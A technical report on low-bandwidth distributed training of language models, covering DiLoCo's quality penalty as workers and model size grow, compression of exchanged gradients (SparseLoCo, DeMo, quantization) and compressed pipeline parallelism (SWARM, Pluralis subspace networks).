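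In a further test with between 5 and 300 local steps per round, longer rounds raised the loss, but less so for larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports the opposite trend with size for very long rounds. Rounds of 1,000 local steps did little harm to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model used a different dataset, which muddies the comparison, but the result is still a reason not to assume that big models tolerate rounds of any length. In another test, training on 4 or 16 times the usual number of tokens, with up to four workers, left the pattern in Charles and colleagues' results essentially unchanged.

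### What a difference in loss costs in compute

Loss falls so slowly as compute rises that making up for a 1% penalty takes a lot more compute. The penalty is usually measured by how much less compute data-parallel training would have needed to reach the same, worse loss.

Training compute is about C = 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20P and so C = 120P². Substituting this into the data-parallel law makes loss proportional to C^−0.0477. Multiplying loss by some factor therefore corresponds to dividing compute by that factor raised to the power 1/0.0477, or about 21. For a 1% higher loss, compute is divided by 1.01^21, or about 1.23.

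For the 2.4-billion-parameter model with eight workers, the loss ratio is 2.351/2.326 = 1.0107. The compute factor is 1.25, meaning data-parallel training would have reached the same loss with 80% of the compute. This factor is about 1.6 at 180 million parameters and 1.4 at 550 million, so the compute penalty, like the loss penalty, shrinks as models grow.

Epoch AI concludes from the same study that going from one worker to eight reduces model quality as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. It does not show its calculation, but the method above, with one-worker DiLoCo as the baseline, gives a factor of 1.5 at 550 million parameters and 1.4 at 2.4 billion. These factors compare the compute needed to reach the same loss, whereas the table compares losses at equal compute.

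Epoch AI then extends the figure to 10,000 workers by assuming that every further eightfold increase in workers multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5. Going from one worker to 10,000 takes log 10,000 / log 8 = 4.43 eightfold increases, and 1.5^4.43 is about 6. A run with 10,000 workers would therefore need about six times the compute of a centralised run to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this estimate naive. The data cover one eightfold increase, and the estimate adds almost three and a half more, reaching 1,250 times the largest number of workers that Charles and colleagues tried.

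Experiments with more workers suggest that the penalty does not grow so evenly. Horoi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.633 with data-parallel training, 2.675 with DiLoCo on eight workers and 2.863 with DiLoCo on 64. The 64-worker result was barely better than the 2.881 that their 178-million-parameter model reached with data-parallel training and about an eighth of the compute. For the larger model, interpolating between the two data-parallel results gives a compute penalty of about 1.5 for eight workers, in line with Epoch AI's figure, and about 7 for 64. The naive rule gives 2.25 for 64 workers and less than 7 even for 10,000.

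Better methods recover much of this. In experiments by Belilovsky and colleagues at 512 million parameters, the best 64-worker run reached a loss of 2.646 with an optimizer called SPlus, and the best data-parallel run reached 2.563 with a related optimizer called SOAP. By the same kind of interpolation, the penalty is about twofold. Comparing each method at its best is the fair test because a company with one big data centre can adopt a better optimizer too.

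DiLoCo's loss also gets closer to that of data-parallel training as models grow, even with many workers. With 64 workers, Horoi and colleagues found that DiLoCo's loss was 10.9% higher at 178 million parameters and 8.7% higher at 512 million. But the larger model also had a total batch four times as big, so each worker got about 32,000 tokens per step instead of 8,000 and had a less noisy gradient. We therefore can't separate the effect of model size from that of batch size in this experiment.

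If noise is the main problem, the number of workers matters less than how much text each one gets. Dividing DeepSeek-V3's largest batch of 63 million tokens among 10,000 workers would give each 6,300 tokens, fewer than in the smaller of those two experiments. Dividing the 1.1-billion-token batch of Epoch AI's hypothetical giant run would give each 110,000. Using 10,000 workers might be very wasteful in the first run and tolerable in the second, but a rule based only on the number of workers would treat both runs the same.

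Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a more detailed model that multiplies separate efficiency factors for infrequent synchronization, compression and divergence between workers. Divergence usually causes the largest loss, with a factor between 0.90 and 0.15. For a 160-billion-parameter model with 34 workers, the overall efficiency is 0.37, so the run needs 2.7 times the compute of a centralised one, compared with about 2 times under the naive rule. Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 workers and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many workers. Rahman considers these extrapolations mostly pessimistic, but with so little data they could be wrong in either direction.

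The conversion from loss to compute is uncertain for large models. Language is partly unpredictable, so some loss would remain however much compute a developer used. The simple laws above omit this floor. When Thérien and colleagues fitted similar laws to models of up to 1.76 billion parameters, the version without a floor mispredicted the losses at 3.1 billion parameters by about 5.6%, and the version with one by 1.1%. With a floor, closing a given gap in loss takes more compute, because less of the loss can be removed. Between Charles and colleagues' 4- and 10-billion-parameter models, the data-parallel loss fell more slowly than their law predicts, and at that rate a 1% difference in loss corresponds to a factor of 1.34 in compute instead of 1.23. A penalty that stays at 0.3% of the loss can therefore still grow with model size when measured in compute.

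### Comparing at equal time

Charles and colleagues also argue that DiLoCo is faster, based on a different comparison. DiLoCo works well with larger batches than data-parallel training does. According to their fitted scaling laws, the best batch size for a 2.4-billion-parameter model is about 3.3 times as large for DiLoCo with four workers as for data-parallel training. For a fixed number of tokens, the run therefore needs about 3.3 times fewer sequential steps.

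The team calculated idealised training times for networks of 10, 100 and 400 Gbps between data centres, assuming that the number of chips grows in proportion to the batch. DiLoCo finished sooner in almost every case, even on the fastest network, where communication was hardly a bottleneck. Only a developer with the extra chips would save this much time, and that developer might accept a slightly worse model or use some of the saved time for more training. For a group with a fixed set of machines and a slow connection, most of the speedup comes from sending less data.

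### When small experiments mislead

In models of up to 550 million parameters, DiLoCo did slightly worse than data-parallel training with two workers and clearly worse with eight. A university team that could only train models of that size might reasonably have dropped the method. With two workers, DiLoCo did better than data-parallel training at 2.4 billion parameters, but that run took about 19 times as much compute as the one at 550 million. Researchers usually test ideas on small models and scale up only the ones that do well, so they can miss a method whose weakness fades with size.

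Thérien and colleagues also found that with 16 workers, the gap between DiLoCo and data-parallel training narrowed as models grew from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters. The same was true of MuLoCo, their version of DiLoCo with a different optimizer on the workers. At 15 billion parameters, MuLoCo with 16 workers nearly matched its own single-worker result. With fewer workers, they did not find the steady improvement that Charles and colleagues had reported. They could not say why, but suggest differences in data, tuning and how each team measured loss as possible reasons. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a later variant that matched data-parallel training on benchmarks with eight workers. The paper connects its results to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that methods built to exploit massive compute eventually outperform others.

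Small experiments can also overstate how much a method will help larger models. With eight workers, IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo was 2.4% at 512 million parameters but only 1.2% at one billion, partly because DiLoCo itself improves with model size. Training on separate workers reduces quality most in small models, so a technique that recovers the lost quality will show its largest gains there.

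The evidence is thinnest for large models with many workers. No study has covered both:

| Study | Largest model, and most workers used with it | Most workers in any run, and largest model used with them |
|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion parameters, 4 workers | 8 workers, 2.4 billion parameters |
| Thérien and colleagues | 15 billion, 16 workers | 16 workers, 15 billion |
| Horoi and colleagues | 1 billion, 8 workers | 128 workers, 178 million |
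| Belilovsky and colleagues | 512 million, 96 workers | 96 workers, 512 million |

Cost is part of the reason the loss of quality is hard to measure at large scale. Horoi and colleagues attribute the limits of their study to the computing resources available in academia, and they ran out of memory when they tried 128 workers with the 512-million-parameter model. Even Covenant-72B, the largest DiLoCo-based run that Rahman found, has no data-parallel counterpart trained on the same data, so its loss of quality cannot be measured.

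A whole cluster can act as one worker, so a company that joins five large data centres would have only five workers, and experiments suggest that its model would lose almost no quality. An open run in which 10,000 participants each train their own copy would have far more workers than any experiment has tested. Its organisers could reduce the loss of quality by grouping machines into fewer, larger workers, but the machines within each group would then have to communicate at every step.

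## Compressing what the machines exchange

Local steps make exchanges rare, but each outer gradient still contains one number for every parameter. At 16 bits per number, the outer gradient for a model with 72 billion parameters is about 1.15 terabits, which takes more than three hours to send at 100 Mbps. Workers can shorten the message by using fewer bits for each number, by sending only some of the numbers, or by sending a smaller summary from which the receiver rebuilds an approximation.

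### Fewer bits per number

Quantization replaces each number with the nearest of a few levels. With 2 bits there are four levels. The sender transmits the four levels once and then a 2-bit code for every number, and the receiver looks up each code. The difference between the original number and its level is lost.

With so few levels, their placement matters. Suppose four entries are 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 8. Evenly spaced levels would be −0.2, 2.5, 5.3 and 8, so the first three entries would all become −0.2, two of them with the wrong sign. Statistical quantization places the levels according to where the numbers lie. Thérien and colleagues compared the two methods on a 416-million-parameter model with eight workers and 30 local steps. At 4 bits or more, neither method harmed training, which agrees with the results for Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit messages. At 2 bits, evenly spaced levels badly damaged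 training, but statistical ones did not.

Averaging can add further errors. In a common form of all-reduce, partial sums travel around a ring of workers, and each worker has to round the sum again before passing it on. Thérien and colleagues instead had every worker send each portion of its numbers directly to the worker that averages that portion. Rounding then happens only twice, before and after the averaging, however many workers there are.

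### Only the largest entries

In top-k sparsification, a worker sends only the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their positions. The receiver writes them into a list of zeros at those positions. The other entries, often more than 95% of the total, are lost.

In a sparse message, the position of a value can take up more space than the value itself. In a list of 4,096 entries, a position takes 12 bits, so sending a 2-bit value takes 14 bits. Different workers also pick different entries, so the average of many sparse messages is much less sparse than any one of them. Workers therefore usually collect everyone's messages and average them locally. Each worker uploads one short message, but the amount it downloads grows with the number of workers.

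### Low-rank summaries

A layer's weights form a matrix, and so does the change to them. Low-rank compression splits this change into independent directions of different strengths, as the merging method Iso-C does, and keeps only the r strongest. Instead of a matrix with p rows and q columns, the worker sends one of size p × r and another of size r × q, and the receiver multiplies them. With p = q = 8,192 and r = 64, the worker sends about 1 million numbers instead of 67 million. It doesn't have to send the numbers' positions, but the compression discards everything in the weaker directions.

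### Error feedback

With error feedback, the worker stores what compression left out and adds it to the next message. If e is the stored error and Δ is the new outer gradient, the worker compresses e + Δ, sends the result, and keeps the remainder as the new e.

In the following example, a worker has three parameters and can send only one entry per round.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
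| Round 1: outer gradient | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Sent | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stored | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Round 2: outer gradient | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Outer gradient plus store | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Sent | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Stored | 4 | 0 | −2 |

Error feedback lets the second message deliver both rounds' adjustments to entry 2 at once. Otherwise, the worker would have sent entry 1 both times, and the second parameter would never have changed. Entry 3 keeps growing in the store until the worker sends it.

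The drawback is that adjustments arrive late, after the model has changed. Many methods therefore multiply the store by a number β slightly below 1 each round, so old remainders fade. With β = 0.95, entry 2 would reach 5.85 instead of 6.

Error feedback also has theoretical support. The analysis in *Error Feedback for Muon and Friends* (2025) requires a "contractive" compressor, whose error is on average smaller than the original by at least a fixed fraction. Top-k meets this condition because it keeps the largest entries. The paper's method also compresses traffic from the server to the workers by sending only the difference between the new model and the copy they already have.

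### DeMo

*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), from the start-up Nous Research, still has workers exchange data at every step but compresses it heavily. Each worker keeps its own momentum, a running total of its gradients. The worker cuts this total into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and rewrites each block as a sum of 4,096 wave patterns, using the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG images. It sends the k largest coefficients of each block and subtracts them from its momentum, so the momentum also serves as the error-feedback store. The workers add up all the coefficients, reverse the transform, and move each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the result.

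The transform helps because one coefficient slightly adjusts all 4,096 parameters in a block, while an ordinary entry adjusts only one. The subtraction is essential because without it, the workers in Peng and colleagues' tests kept sending much the same coefficients. Subtracting only a fifth of what they sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

For a model with about 1.2 billion parameters and k = 8, each worker sent 27.6 megabytes per step, 88 times less than in data-parallel training. Each worker sent only one coefficient in 512, but the reduction was smaller than 512-fold because the published sizes imply that each coefficient and its position took 12 bytes, compared with 2 bytes for an ordinary gradient entry.

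After 100 billion tokens, DeMo did about as well as data-parallel training with AdamW's recommended settings. In shorter runs with 300 million parameters and a thoroughly tuned AdamW, DeMo did worse for the same number of updates. It beat DiLoCo at similar compression. It also beat PowerSGD, a low-rank method that sent 26 times less data at rank 32 and lost a lot of quality below rank 16. With eight workers and k = 32, DeMo reduces uploads by a factor of 128 but downloads only by a factor of 16, not counting the positions. Peng and colleagues intend it mainly for linking a small number of data centres.

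### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo combines sparsification with DiLoCo's local steps. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) first tried sparsifying the outer gradients and applying DiLoCo's usual outer momentum. This worked badly at high compression, even with error feedback. They attribute this to momentum repeating the large entries in later rounds until those entries dominate the updates.

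SparseLoCo therefore has no outer momentum. After H local steps, each worker multiplies its store of unsent updates by 0.95 and adds its new outer gradient. It divides the result for each weight matrix into 64 × 64 blocks and picks the k largest entries in each block, so no part of the model goes without updates. It then quantizes the chosen values to 2 bits, sends them, and subtracts the quantized values from the store. The workers average the messages, multiply the average by an outer learning rate, and subtract the result from the shared parameters.

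The share of entries sent is called the density. At a density of 3.12%, k is 128. Since the order of the entries does not matter, their positions need only log₂ C(4096, 128) / 128 = 6.3 bits each in theory, where C(4096, 128) is the number of ways to choose 128 entries out of 4,096. Sarfi and colleagues achieve 6.6 bits in practice, or 8.6 bits per entry including the value.

The store can replace part of the outer momentum because both are running totals of past outer gradients. In a test with 512 million parameters, removing outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. Letting each worker keep its own momentum total gave a loss of 2.759, as expected, since averaging those totals is equivalent to keeping one total of the averaged gradients. Removing the largest 25% of entries from each worker's total after every round still gave 2.761. A store that regularly loses its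 largest entries can therefore still provide much of the benefit of outer momentum.

DiLoCo's momentum eventually multiplies a steady outer gradient by seven, whereas SparseLoCo's store, with an outer learning rate of 1, only delays adjustments and never increases their total. Some of the store's benefit may come from filtering, because adjustments that reverse from round to round cancel in it, while consistent ones add up until the worker sends them. Sarfi and colleagues also suggest that sending only the largest entries reduces interference between workers.

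The main comparison used a 512-million-parameter model, 10 billion tokens and eight workers, with 15 local steps for DiLoCo and SparseLoCo. The last column shows the size of each message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Loss | One message | Exchanges | Total sent per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
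| DeMo, 0.78% density | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% density | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% density | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

At 3.12% density, SparseLoCo nearly matched data-parallel training while sending about 890 times less data. It also beat DiLoCo, which is surprising for a method that discards so much. Part of that lead may come from a weak DiLoCo baseline, whose loss was 2.6% above that of data-parallel training. Horoi and colleagues got DiLoCo within 1.6% with the same number of workers and parameters.

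SparseLoCo's lead over DiLoCo also shrinks as models grow. With 16 workers, 50 local steps and 6.25% density, SparseLoCo's loss was 2.82 and DiLoCo's 2.87 at 512 million parameters. At 2 billion, the losses were 2.36 and 2.37, while data-parallel training reached 2.34. On a 645-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, SparseLoCo reached 2.741, DiLoCo 2.803 and data-parallel training 2.739. Even if the lead disappears in larger models, matching DiLoCo's loss with a fraction of the traffic would still be useful.

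### The size of one message

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet and reported compression of more than 146-fold. Readers can check this figure and calculate the size of a message from the paper's settings.

From each block of 4,096 entries, the machines sent 64, or 1.56%. Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, because the team found that encoding the positions more tightly slowed things down too much. (Sarfi and colleagues' July 2026 version describes a tighter encoding with negligible overhead.) A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Uncompressed, at 32 bits per entry, it would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. The compression is 73-fold compared with 16-bit entries, the usual size in this report's other comparisons, and about 18-fold compared with the 4-bit numbers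 of Streaming DiLoCo.

The model has about 17.6 million blocks, so one message is 15.75 gigabits, or just under 2 gigabytes. This table shows how long it takes to send at 100 Mbps.

| Format | Size | Time at 100 Mbps |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per parameter | 288 GB | 6.4 hours |
| 16 bits per parameter | 144 GB | 3.2 hours |
| 4 bits per parameter | 36 GB | 48 minutes |
| SparseLoCo | 1.97 GB | 2.6 minutes |

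Downloads are a bigger problem because each of 20 workers has to fetch the other 19 workers' messages. These total 37 gigabytes, about as much as one complete outer gradient at 4 bits per parameter, and take ten minutes to download at 500 Mbps.

These times conflict with the reported ones. Lidin and colleagues report an average communication time of 70 seconds per round with 20 workers, none of which exceeded 110 Mbps for uploads or 500 Mbps for downloads. At 110 Mbps, sending one message takes 143 seconds. Either the messages were smaller than the stated settings imply, or the 70 seconds does not cover the whole transfer.

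### Changing the workers' optimizer

Compression can only preserve what is in the outer gradient, whose quality depends on the workers' optimizer. MuLoCo replaces DiLoCo's AdamW with Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Instead of scaling each parameter separately, Muon takes the momentum of a whole weight matrix, splits it into independent directions, and gives them all equal strength. If the momentum matrix is UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, Muon's update is approximately UVᵀ. This resembles Iso-C, except that Muon equalizes the strengths at every local step, while Iso-C does so once, after averaging.

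Muon's steps are all nearly the same size, so no worker's step dominates the average. In Thérien and colleagues' tests, the workers' outer gradients also agreed better, and averaging them lost less. Muon needs one running average per parameter instead of AdamW's two, and it lengthened training by less than 1%. At 3.1 billion parameters, MuLoCo could use batches two to four times larger than DiLoCo's before quality suffered, so it needs fewer steps and fewer exchanges.

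On the 416-million-parameter model, MuLoCo reached a lower loss than DiLoCo at every compression level. Sparsification still reduced quality, because MuLoCo keeps the outer momentum that SparseLoCo drops. Thérien and colleagues concluded that sending every entry at 2 bits was more attractive than sending 5–10% of them with their positions.

The larger runs did not use compression, and MuLoCo's advantage is less clear at 15 billion parameters. With 16 workers, its loss was 1.917, slightly higher than DiLoCo's 1.906. MuLoCo was 2.8% behind data-parallel training with Muon, while DiLoCo was 1.0% behind data-parallel training with AdamW. However, MuLoCo did slightly better on average across seven benchmarks. This single comparison does not settle which method is better, because the settings were extrapolated from smaller models without tuning and MuLoCo used a larger batch.

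*LoRDO* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, February 2026) applies the low-rank idea to the optimizer. Each worker stores AdamW's running averages for only r directions per weight matrix. If each worker derives these directions from its own small batch, they are noisy and differ between workers. Deriving them from the averaged outer gradient gives better directions, but training then gets stuck, because every update lies within the chosen directions and the next choice can only return the same ones. LoRDO avoids this by adding some of the full, unprojected gradient to every local step.

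LoRDO trained a model with 720 million parameters to a perplexity of 10.41, using four workers, 32 local steps and an eighth of the full number of directions. Data-parallel training reached 10.34 with the same low-rank optimizer and 9.85 with the full optimizer. Most of the loss in quality therefore came from the low-rank optimizer, and very little came from training separately.

Jovanović and colleagues report that LoRDO communicates about 25 times less than full data-parallel training, but all of that reduction comes from taking 32 local steps between exchanges. LoRDO adds part of the full gradient, which makes the outer gradient full-rank again, so the workers have to send it whole. Low-rank compression shrinks only the optimizer's running averages, which LoRDO synchronizes and DiLoCo does not send. For a square matrix at these settings, a LoRDO exchange is less than half the size of one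 that includes AdamW's full running averages, but almost 40% larger than DiLoCo's. LoRDO's main advantage over DiLoCo is that it uses less memory, since its running averages take up an eighth of the space.

### Which savings multiply

The savings from local steps and moderate quantization multiply, as they did in Streaming DiLoCo. Synchronizing one group of layers at a time also works with SparseLoCo. On a model with about one billion parameters, splitting the layers into three groups cut the largest burst of data from 35 to 11.7 megabytes, and the loss stayed at 2.51.

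Quantization can also be combined with sparsification, within limits. In SparseLoCo, 2-bit values gave the same loss as 32-bit values (2.70), but 1-bit values raised it to 4.79. DeMo's wave transform does not suit local steps. Adding it to SparseLoCo raised the loss from 2.72 to 2.75.

The most important conflict is between sparsification and long rounds, because a worker that takes more local steps makes meaningful changes to more of the model and so has to send more entries. The table shows the best reported density for the 512-million-parameter model with eight workers. The runs in the last row used twice as much text, so their losses are not comparable with the others.

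| Local steps | Best density | SparseLoCo loss | DiLoCo loss | Entries sent per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.76 | 0.21% of the model |
| 50 | 12.5% | 2.78 | 2.81 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 25% | 2.82 | 2.87 | 0.25% |
| 250 | 50% | 2.73 | 2.77 | 0.20% |

The best density rises almost in proportion to the length of the round, so the number of entries sent per training step hardly changes. At 50% density, marking the positions of the entries takes one bit per parameter and sending their values takes another bit, so the total is no smaller than quantizing every entry to 2 bits. A group can still choose a lower density and accept a worse model. At 250 local steps, a density of 12.5% gave a loss of 2.79, slightly worse than DiLoCo, and a density of 3.12% gave 2.97.

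This makes the 72-billion-parameter run, which used 30 local steps and a density of 1.56%, harder to judge. In the small tests, that density gave a lower loss than DiLoCo at 15 local steps but a higher one at 50 (2.89 against 2.81). A density this low may harm larger models less, but there was no matching uncompressed run to test this.

Low-rank methods also work less well with long rounds. In LoRDO's tests on a 16-million-parameter model, using 8 directions per matrix became much less reliable than using 128 as the machines synchronized less often, and some runs risked diverging.

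The controlled experiments that support strong compression used small models, with 416 million parameters for MuLoCo, 720 million for LoRDO, about 1.2 billion for DeMo and 2 billion for SparseLoCo. Compressing the messages also does not shrink the model itself. Every worker in the Covenant-72B run had to hold and train a complete copy of the model, so each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips.

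## Splitting a model that no participant can hold

A machine without enough memory for a full copy of the model cannot be a DiLoCo worker on its own, however good its connection. Several such machines can split one copy and act as a single worker, but they then have to exchange data throughout every training step.

### How much memory training takes

Training with AdamW requires storing at least four numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages. At 32 bits each, they take up 16 bytes per parameter. Storing parameters and gradients at 16 bits usually saves no memory, because developers then keep an extra 32-bit copy of the parameters for accuracy.

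| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 GB | 280 GB |
| Gradients | 32 GB | 280 GB |
| AdamW's running averages | 64 GB | 560 GB |
| Total | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |

A high-end consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, enough to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. An H100 has 80 GB, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB, enough for 40 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model fits on that server but needs at least six RTX 4090s. The 70-billion-parameter model needs two such servers, or one with eight B200s, which has about 1,440 GB.

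Long (2024) estimates in *Decentralized Training Looms* that one layer of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up about 2 GB in 16-bit form. A layer that size has roughly a billion parameters and needs 16 GB to train, so a consumer card can hold one layer but not two. The model has 80 layers, so it would need 80 cards. These figures leave out activations (the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next) and the old shared parameters and outer momentum that DiLoCo stores.

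A machine can keep part of the model in its cheaper main memory and load each layer when it needs it. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) found that this is faster than splitting the model when layers are moderately wide, but much slower when they are as wide as those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Each machine still has to synchronize the whole model with the others. Alternatively, each machine can store a share of the parameters and fetch the rest as needed. Over a 100 Mbps line, that adds about five and a half minutes to every forward and backward pass of a model with only a billion parameters.

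### Passing activations down a line of machines

Pipeline parallelism avoids moving the parameters by permanently assigning each machine a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The first machine runs a piece of text through its layers and sends the resulting activations to the second, and so on. The last machine compares the predictions with the real text and starts the backward calculation. Each machine then calculates the gradients for its own layers and sends back the gradient of the activations it received, which the previous machine needs to calculate its own gradients.

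With only one piece of text in a four-stage pipeline, each machine works a quarter of the time. Developers therefore split the batch into microbatches, so that the first machine can start the second microbatch while the second machine processes the first. If all stages are equally fast, a pipeline with p stages and m microbatches leaves each machine idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. With four stages and 12 microbatches, that is 20%. A 32-stage pipeline needs 124 microbatches to reach the same figure. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions asynchronous schedules as a way to hide communication. These schedules let machines keep working before the latest update is complete, but some gradients are then computed from outdated parameters.

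These calculations assume that sending takes no time. Snewin's example in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* is a 7.5-billion-parameter model with one layer on each machine. For every token, a layer outputs 4,096 numbers (the model's width). A text of 4,096 tokens at 32 bits per number therefore produces about 537 megabits of activations, which take 5.4 seconds to send at 100 Mbps. An RTX 3090, an older consumer card, needs only 0.04 to 0.07 seconds to run the text through its layer. Sending takes about a hundred times as long as computing, and the text has to cross 31 links before the backward pass can begin.

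Local steps do not help here, because each machine needs the previous machine's activations before it can start. Bigger batches do not help either, because pipeline traffic grows in proportion to the amount of text processed, while data-parallel traffic does not.

### Why wider models suffer less

Doubling a model's width doubles the number of activations for each token. But a layer's weight matrices double in both dimensions, so they have four times as many entries and need four times the arithmetic. The next machine therefore does twice as much arithmetic for each number it receives. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law, because multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, while the result has only n² numbers to send.

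They tested it on a pipeline of 12 servers, each running one layer on one V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. The links ran at 500 Mbps, and the table shows how often the chips were busy, with and without an added delay typical of links between continents.

| Width | Data sent | Arithmetic | Busy, no added delay | Busy, 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1× | 1× | 18% | 3% |
| 4,096 | 5.3× | 28× | 32% | 15% |
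| 12,288 (as in GPT-3) | 16× | 250× | 82% | 60% |

From the narrowest to the widest model, the data grew 16-fold and the arithmetic 250-fold, so the chips did almost 16 times as much work per number received. Making a model deeper does not have this effect if the extra layers go on extra machines. Putting three of the widest layers on each machine kept the chips busy more than 90% of the time, but this takes three times the memory.

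Faster chips lose part of their speed advantage because the waiting time stays the same. If a chip is busy 82% of the time, one eight times as fast (roughly the step from a V100 to an H100) would be busy only about 36% of the time.

SWARM puts several machines on each stage and sends more microbatches to the faster ones. Every few minutes, a machine can move from the least busy stage to the busiest. In simulations based on 32 hours of real machine arrivals and departures, these moves kept throughput at 96% of the best possible level, compared with 83% without them.

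In the main test, Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud servers, each with one T4, a low-power Nvidia chip. It learned about as well as a data-parallel run on 128 much faster A100s. The model needed as much arithmetic as one with 13 billion parameters but had only about 1 billion, because each stage reused the same weights for 16 layers. With this reuse, the T4s ran at 92% of the speed they would have reached on a perfect network, and A100s at 66%. Without it, there were many more gradients to synchronize, and the T4s fell to 46% and the A100s to 32%.

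### Confining activations to a subspace

SWARM also sent activations at 8 bits per number instead of 16, which barely affected quality in a smaller test. Compressing activations much further is harder than compressing outer gradients. Errors in different workers' outer gradients partly cancel when averaged, and error feedback can add what one message left out to a later one. An error in an activation directly affects the next layer's calculation, and compression adds more errors at every boundary.

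Pluralis, a start-up working on open training, developed Protocol Models to get around this. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its own contribution to the activations it receives. The activations at any boundary are therefore the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token at the start) plus the contributions of all the layers so far. Each contribution comes out of a weight matrix called a projection matrix. If the rows of every projection matrix lie in the same small set of directions, or subspace, then so does the sum of the contributions.

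Suppose each activation has three numbers and layers can add only multiples of the direction (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). A token's embedding is (5, 0, 1), and the layers so far have added (2, 4, 4), which makes (7, 4, 5). The sender subtracts the embedding, finds that the remainder is 6 times the permitted direction, and sends the number 6. The receiver knows the direction and can look up the embedding, so it rebuilds (7, 4, 5) exactly.

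In the real system, the width is 4,096 and the subspace has 40 directions, so each machine sends 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096, about a hundredth as much. If U is the matrix of these directions, the sender computes z = (x − e)U from the activations x and the fixed embedding e, and the receiver computes x = zUᵀ + e. The same projection compresses the gradients on the way back. It discards only the part of the gradient that would have moved the projection matrices out of the subspace, which the method doesn't allow. In Snewin's example, hundredfold compression cuts the transfer from over five seconds to about 0.05 seconds, roughly as long as the card spends computing.

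The compression is lossless in that the receiver gets exactly what the restricted model produced. This doesn't guarantee that the restricted model learns as well as an ordinary one, but Ramasinghe and colleagues have some reason to expect it to, because they found that the projection matrices of ordinary models depend on fewer and fewer directions as training proceeds.

The method puts several restrictions on the model:

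- All layers have to share one subspace, which changes only slightly, about every 500 steps.
- Embeddings need far more than 40 directions, so most of each embedding stays fixed from the start, and every machine stores a copy. Only the part inside the subspace can learn.
- AdamW's separate step size for each parameter would push the weights out of the subspace. One projection matrix in each layer therefore gets a single step size per row, and the training software moves the other back into the subspace after every step.
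- If a layer ends by normalizing its output, it cannot learn a separate scale for each number. Pluralis ran into this when it changed the design to deal with sudden jumps in the loss, and it fixed all the scales to one value. Snewin reports little or no effect on learning.

In the largest experiment, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 of Nvidia's L4 chips in North America, Europe and Asia. They split the model into 32 stages of one layer each and deliberately put neighbouring stages in different regions, with links as slow as 60 Mbps. With compression, the run was as fast as an ordinary one in a single region with links of at least 16 Gbps, and its loss fell at the same rate. Without compression, training over the slow links took 13 times as long.

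This is good evidence about speed but weaker evidence about the quality of a fully trained model. In a related test, a 2-billion-parameter model matched its uncompressed counterpart after 12 hours. But at about 600 tokens per second, it had seen only about 26 million tokens, and a model of that size would normally train on about 40 billion. The best evidence on quality comes from a 640-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, which reached a perplexity of 12.53, versus 12.61 with ordinary training. Pluralis later used the method in Node0, a public training run on volunteers' machines.

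### What other researchers found

Tests outside Pluralis have been less favourable. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) compared compressed and ordinary models trained on the same amount of text. Compressing only fourfold raised the loss of a 150-million-parameter model by more than 8%, and compressing eightfold raised the loss of a one-billion-parameter model by 14–15%. By the conversion used earlier for DiLoCo, even an 8% increase corresponds to a fivefold compute penalty.

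Part of the disagreement may come from the optimizer, since Janson and colleagues used Muon and Pluralis designed its restrictions around AdamW. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, January 2026) found a penalty of 2.2% with AdamW and eightfold compression at 512 million parameters. That is much smaller than the penalty Janson and colleagues found, but still worse than what Pluralis reported at hundredfold compression. The size of the subspace does not explain the disagreement, because Janson and colleagues kept 256 directions and Pluralis kept only 40.

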